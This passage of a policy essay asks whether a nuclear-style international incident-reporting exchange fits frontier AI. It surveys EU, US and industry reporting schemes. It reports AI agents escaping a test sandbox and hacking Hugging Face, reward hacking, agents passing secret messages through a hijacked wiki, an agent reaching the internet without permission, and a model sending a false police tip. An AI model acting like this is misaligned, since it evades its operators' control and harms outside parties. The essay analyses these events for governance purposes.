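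The idea had some support before he spoke. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, Wong among them, asked governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Three days later Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, said countries could agree on incident reporting even though they regulate AI differently (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

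The response to the pilot has been polite but vague. According to EconoTimes, Finland and Norway promised expert-level talks among interested countries about AI safety and security, but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Then, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to the version published by Government.nl. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, of sharing timely information about serious incidents and "precursor signals", and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could ...". They do not promise to build one. Singapore is not among the nine governments.

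The declaration also combines activities that the Frontier Model Forum wants to keep separate. A single commitment covers rapid alerts, early warning and information sharing, whether between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. Anyone carrying it out will have to decide which of these to build first. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has complained that the whole declaration lacks teeth.

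The bigger problem is that neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris Declaration, although Bessent took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta did not sign the declaration either. So the two countries that lead in frontier AI are planning to warn each other of emergencies, while a largely separate group of countries discusses learning from failures. A pilot without the United States and China could still gather useful reports from users, since businesses everywhere run American and Chinese models, but it would struggle to find out what went wrong inside the models or to get them fixed.

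Whoever runs a pilot could base the form on the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published in 2025. The framework has 29 criteria for describing an incident, and countries can adapt their use of it to their own laws and policies. It is meant to help policymakers understand incidents in different settings, identify high-risk systems and assess the effects on people and the planet. Karson and Koh list it among the sources for a template that the United States and China could share. According to dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, has called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for frontier AI.

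The OECD's common form is something like the IRS's report template and coding manual. Two countries could both adopt all 29 of its criteria and never send each other a report. An exchange between states would also need national coordinators, a shared database and rules on who may read it.

### Exchanges run by industry

Companies have moved faster than governments to share safety information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share it with each other, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first phase. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at developing biological weapons. A company may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve its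 tests or its defences. Lawyers had to design the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

The exchange between Frontier Model Forum members resembles WANO, the nuclear operators' own exchange, more than the IRS. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The same is largely true of the IRS. No Chinese company belongs to this first group, and no government receives the information, although the Forum is exploring ways to share some of it with governments. The Forum reasonably warns that companies would tell each other less if telling a competitor about a flaw could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator.

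The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software projects, has a separate scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The main objection to using it in place of an exchange between states is that governments are only observers. They have little say over what companies submit and no duty to tell other governments what they know. Nuclear regulators run their own exchange even though operators already share reports through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

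Wong's pilot is the plan closest to the IRS in purpose, and the unsigned US–China brief is the closest in its confidentiality rules, but nobody has yet combined that purpose with those rules.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who may read it | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | States to each other, through a shared database | Events important to safety or useful to others, including near misses | About a month for a preliminary report; flexible for the main one | Approved users, mainly regulators and their experts | Yes, though a treaty requires some form of sharing |
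| IAPS channel (Karson and Koh) | The US and China to each other | Events that need an urgent, large-scale response | None set | The host agencies | Yes |
| Official US–China channel | The US and China to each other | "Serious" incidents, not yet defined | "Prompt" | Not announced | Not announced |
| Unsigned US–China brief | The US and China to each other, through national contact points | Set levels of injury, financial loss or disruption | 48 hours | Confidential; a joint group of developers reviews reports | Yes |
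| Wong's pilot | Users to their governments, which exchange the reports | Serious failures and near misses | None set | Not settled | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies to each other | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities; no incident needed | None; sharing is continuous | Participating companies | Yes |

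## Whether the nuclear model fits AI, assumption by assumption

The argument for copying the IRS rests on six premises:

1. Governments learn of AI incidents from the developers in their own territory.
2. An incident in one country holds lessons for others, because the systems are alike.
3. Sending a report costs a state little.
4. Reporters are more candid if few people can read what they write.
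5. A lesson that takes months to arrive is still useful.
6. The governments that receive a report can act on it.

If all six assumptions hold, governments could prevent some repeat incidents cheaply by exchanging confidential reports. The first assumption matters most, because a government can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

### What governments hear from developers

A British power company reports events to its regulator because its licence requires it. The EU has the closest equivalent for AI. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every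 four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the corrective actions, which is most of what an IRS report contains.

The weak point is the word "serious", which excludes near misses. The Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, requires actual harm: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

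Lawyers disagree about whether even the best-known AI incident of 2026 was reportable under the EU AI Act. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future breaches may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably excludes it, because the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. They add that the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is also investigating Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the Act covers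 models that escape from a test.

Other incidents have reached the AI Office late or informally. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, although the AI Office knew of it. OpenAI did file a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had used in the spring to pass messages to each other, but the Commission would not say when it received it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

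California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will have similar laws from the start of 2027, with a 72-hour limit. All three laws use essentially the same narrow definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials decided the Hugging Face breach did not meet it. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September the governor ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) links the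 order to alarm over such incidents.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 think-tank brief, says the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the comparison of nine industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A threshold based on harm would exclude most of those reports. Companies also exploit narrow definitions. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then left breaches unreported even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

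The American federal process covers much more, but it is voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the process began in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's AI task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. The agencies also set up channels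 for reporting near misses.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes compulsory reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable dangers. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. This is a clever way to include near misses without listing them all in advance, although a developer that made vague claims would have less to report.

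Ortega defends the plan by comparing AI to nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which could all kill thousands of people in a short time, as AI soon might. That risk is a good reason to want reports, but it doesn't show that a system built for reactors would produce useful reports about AI. The plan also covers only models the public can use, so it would have missed the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, though Ortega accepts that the idea could be extended.

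China requires AI companies to report, but the duties the Future of Life Institute lists concern unlawful content rather than dangerous failures. If governments began exchanging incident reports now, they would therefore depend mostly on what companies chose to tell them.

### Whether one incident teaches others

Operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from Beznau because the pressurizers at both plants could mislead operators in the same way. AI developers build their models differently from one another and often replace them within months, so a report could describe a model that nobody uses any more. If many countries use one model over the internet, its developer can correct it for all of them at once, without any government passing on a lesson.

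Models from different companies fail in similar ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The underlying faults can also outlast individual models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. About a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game did this by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

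A report on how a company tested, isolated and monitored its models could be useful for years, in China as much as in America, but one on a single model's exact weakness would go out of date quickly. The exchange would need a fairly narrow subject, though. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms. The database includes cases of a camera mistaking the text on a shirt for a number plate and a chatbot allegedly influencing a teenager towards suicide, which have little in common beyond the involvement of AI. Agents that escape their operators' control are a more promising subject, because their developers face much the same problem.

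AI incidents are also harder to explain than incidents at a power plant. Ortega noted in 2025 that no tool could reliably explain why a model produced a given output. Many of the root causes given in AI incident reports will therefore be educated guesses.

### What a report costs the sender

Filing an IRS report mainly takes staff time, but an AI report might also reveal a company's training methods to competitors or a model's hacking ability to foreign armed forces. It could also help an attacker, because knowing how to get round a model's safeguards might be enough to misuse it, whereas a foreign reader who learns that a relief valve sticks can't use that to damage a reactor from abroad. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* warns that unsafe behaviour can be harder to remove from a model than a security flaw is to patch, so the weakness could remain after the report is shared.

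Rivalry between the United States and China makes this worse. The National Security Agency is one of the three agencies that receive the new American reports, and a defence official is designing the wider process. Their involvement makes sense if incidents are threats to national security, as Ortega argues, but security officials will be reluctant to share what they collect with Beijing.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have routines for sharing information about software flaws and companies resist less. That is sensible for one government acting at home, but rival governments should probably begin with failures of testing and control, since either could use a security flaw against the other.

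The burden of sharing information would also be less even in AI. Most IRS members run reactors and so have something to contribute, but a couple of countries would supply most of the inside information about AI, and the rest would mainly read it.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that a report can be useful without giving away too much. Five weeks after admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach, the company published a technical account that anyone, including rivals, could read. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not disclose everything. A government could likewise wait until the flaws were fixed and leave out the method, as British coordinators word their nuclear reports to avoid export controls.

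### Whether secrecy makes companies candid

AI companies have good reason to fear writing down what went wrong. McGregor explains that plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find an honest record of harm, and that courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Hoefer makes the same point about prosecutors and regulators, who want to know what a company knew and when.

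Confidentiality like the IRS's limits which professionals can read a report, but it doesn't remove a company's fear of reporting, because the company worries more about courts and regulators at home. Only domestic law can protect it from those. According to act legal, the Commission has taken a small step by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements for companies that report early and candidly.

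The usual model for such protection is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes the reporters' identities, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Removing identities works well with a large number of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a reader could often guess which one had written a report.

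*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* also describes a scheme for American railways, copied from the aviation one and again run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The paper predicts similar trouble with AI developers, who compete fiercely and already hold back technical information about their models.

The public has a stronger claim to know about these incidents than about most faults inside a power plant, because AI agents have entered other people's systems. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company took a month to tell the government, and did so by e-mailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since apologised. According to PYMNTS, the company has also pointed out that the industry has no established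 standard for disclosing such behaviour.

The analysis of an incident could stay confidential even when the incident itself is made public. The developer would promptly tell those affected and publish a short notice, while the longer account of who missed what would go to a restricted exchange. Separate channels also fit the finding in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* that few systems succeed in both teaching lessons and imposing penalties, because people report less when they expect a fine.

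### Whether months are fast enough

A nuclear plant runs for decades, so a lesson that takes a year to arrive may still prevent an accident. Delay matters more in AI. On 26 May 2026 one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, and the break-in at Hugging Face began about six weeks later. Under the IRS's original deadlines, a preliminary report on the May event would have been due in late June, before the break-in, and the main report in late August, after it.

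A reporting deadline only helps once somebody has noticed the incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Hoefer notes that the company did not detect it until late September. The police heard in early October. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay very little, so the logs and monitoring that GovAI and the federal agencies ask for may matter more than a shorter deadline.

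An AI exchange could send reports in stages, as the EU's code requires and the IRS allows. The preliminary report would have to become routine, because many readers would need the information before the full analysis was ready. The coordinators would also need to meet more often than once a year.

### What recipients can do

A nuclear regulator can order changes at a plant. Ortega would give an American agency a similar power over AI. After investigating an incident, the agency could require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, but the new federal practices are voluntary. The EU is further along. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. The unit with these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

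Most other governments have no frontier developer to give orders to. They can still protect themselves by limiting what AI agents may do in public services, fixing vulnerable software and checking whether an agent has already been in their systems. These measures would help against an intruder like the one in Australia, but would do little about a fault inside a model, which only the developer can correct.

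Regulators often don't act on reports even when they have the power to. INSAG guessed that only a few per cent of IRS reports led to action abroad, and AI has no settled methods of investigation to make the reports more convincing. GovAI sensibly wants developers to plan a fix for each failure, and somebody to check that they carry it out.

### The Hugging Face breach as an IRS report

It is unclear who would have reported the breach if an IRS for AI had existed in July 2026. The developer was American, but no American office served as a national coordinator, California did not consider the incident reportable, and the federal channels did not yet exist. The AI Office had heard from OpenAI, so a European coordinator might have reported an American company's incident first. This problem rarely arises with reactors, because each plant is in one country and answers to that country's regulator.

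The event would easily have qualified under the IRS criteria, which cover serious deficiencies even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI published enough information to fill in most of the form.

| Part of the report | What OpenAI's account supplies | What a coordinator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | Agents left an isolated test and broke into another company's systems | Nothing more |
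| Narrative | Early signs in May; break-in from 10 July; public notice by Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's alert on 19 July and disclosure on 21 July | Why the early signs did not reach the right people, which OpenAI was still reviewing in August |
| Safety assessment | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data; isolation failed; after a security alert, staff began stopping the tests | An estimate of how much worse it could have been |
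| Direct causes | Agents searched for answers outside the test, under reduced safeguards, and exploited software flaws | A version that leaves out the method |
| Root causes | Training had rewarded some cheating; agents kept going on tasks that seemed impossible; they cooperated without permission | Evidence of how much each cause contributed |
| Corrective actions | OpenAI quarantined the main model, delayed training and tightened isolation and monitoring | An outside check that the changes work |
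| Search codes | None; "control incident" in the later American guidance would fit | A list of codes that all countries use |

The lessons field would be the most useful. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. One lesson is to give an agent an acceptable way to stop when it can't finish a task. Another is to watch for agents communicating without permission. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

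A report on the events of May would have been more useful than one on the breach. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were. The tests resumed within days. Much the same happened after the Davis-Besse event in 1977. The May events harmed nobody outside the company, so the European and Californian definitions would probably have excluded them. The American guidance of October would probably include them, because the agents had already got round their operator's limits.

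An international exchange would not have prevented this breach, since the information was already inside OpenAI. It could have warned other developers who test their models' hacking skills, and the outside laboratories that run such tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during one such test. Chinese developers could use the lesson too, as OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. All of them could read OpenAI's public account from 26 August. A confidential exchange would have added whatever OpenAI was willing to share only in private, and each country would have had an official whose job was to ask local developers whether they were making the same mistake.
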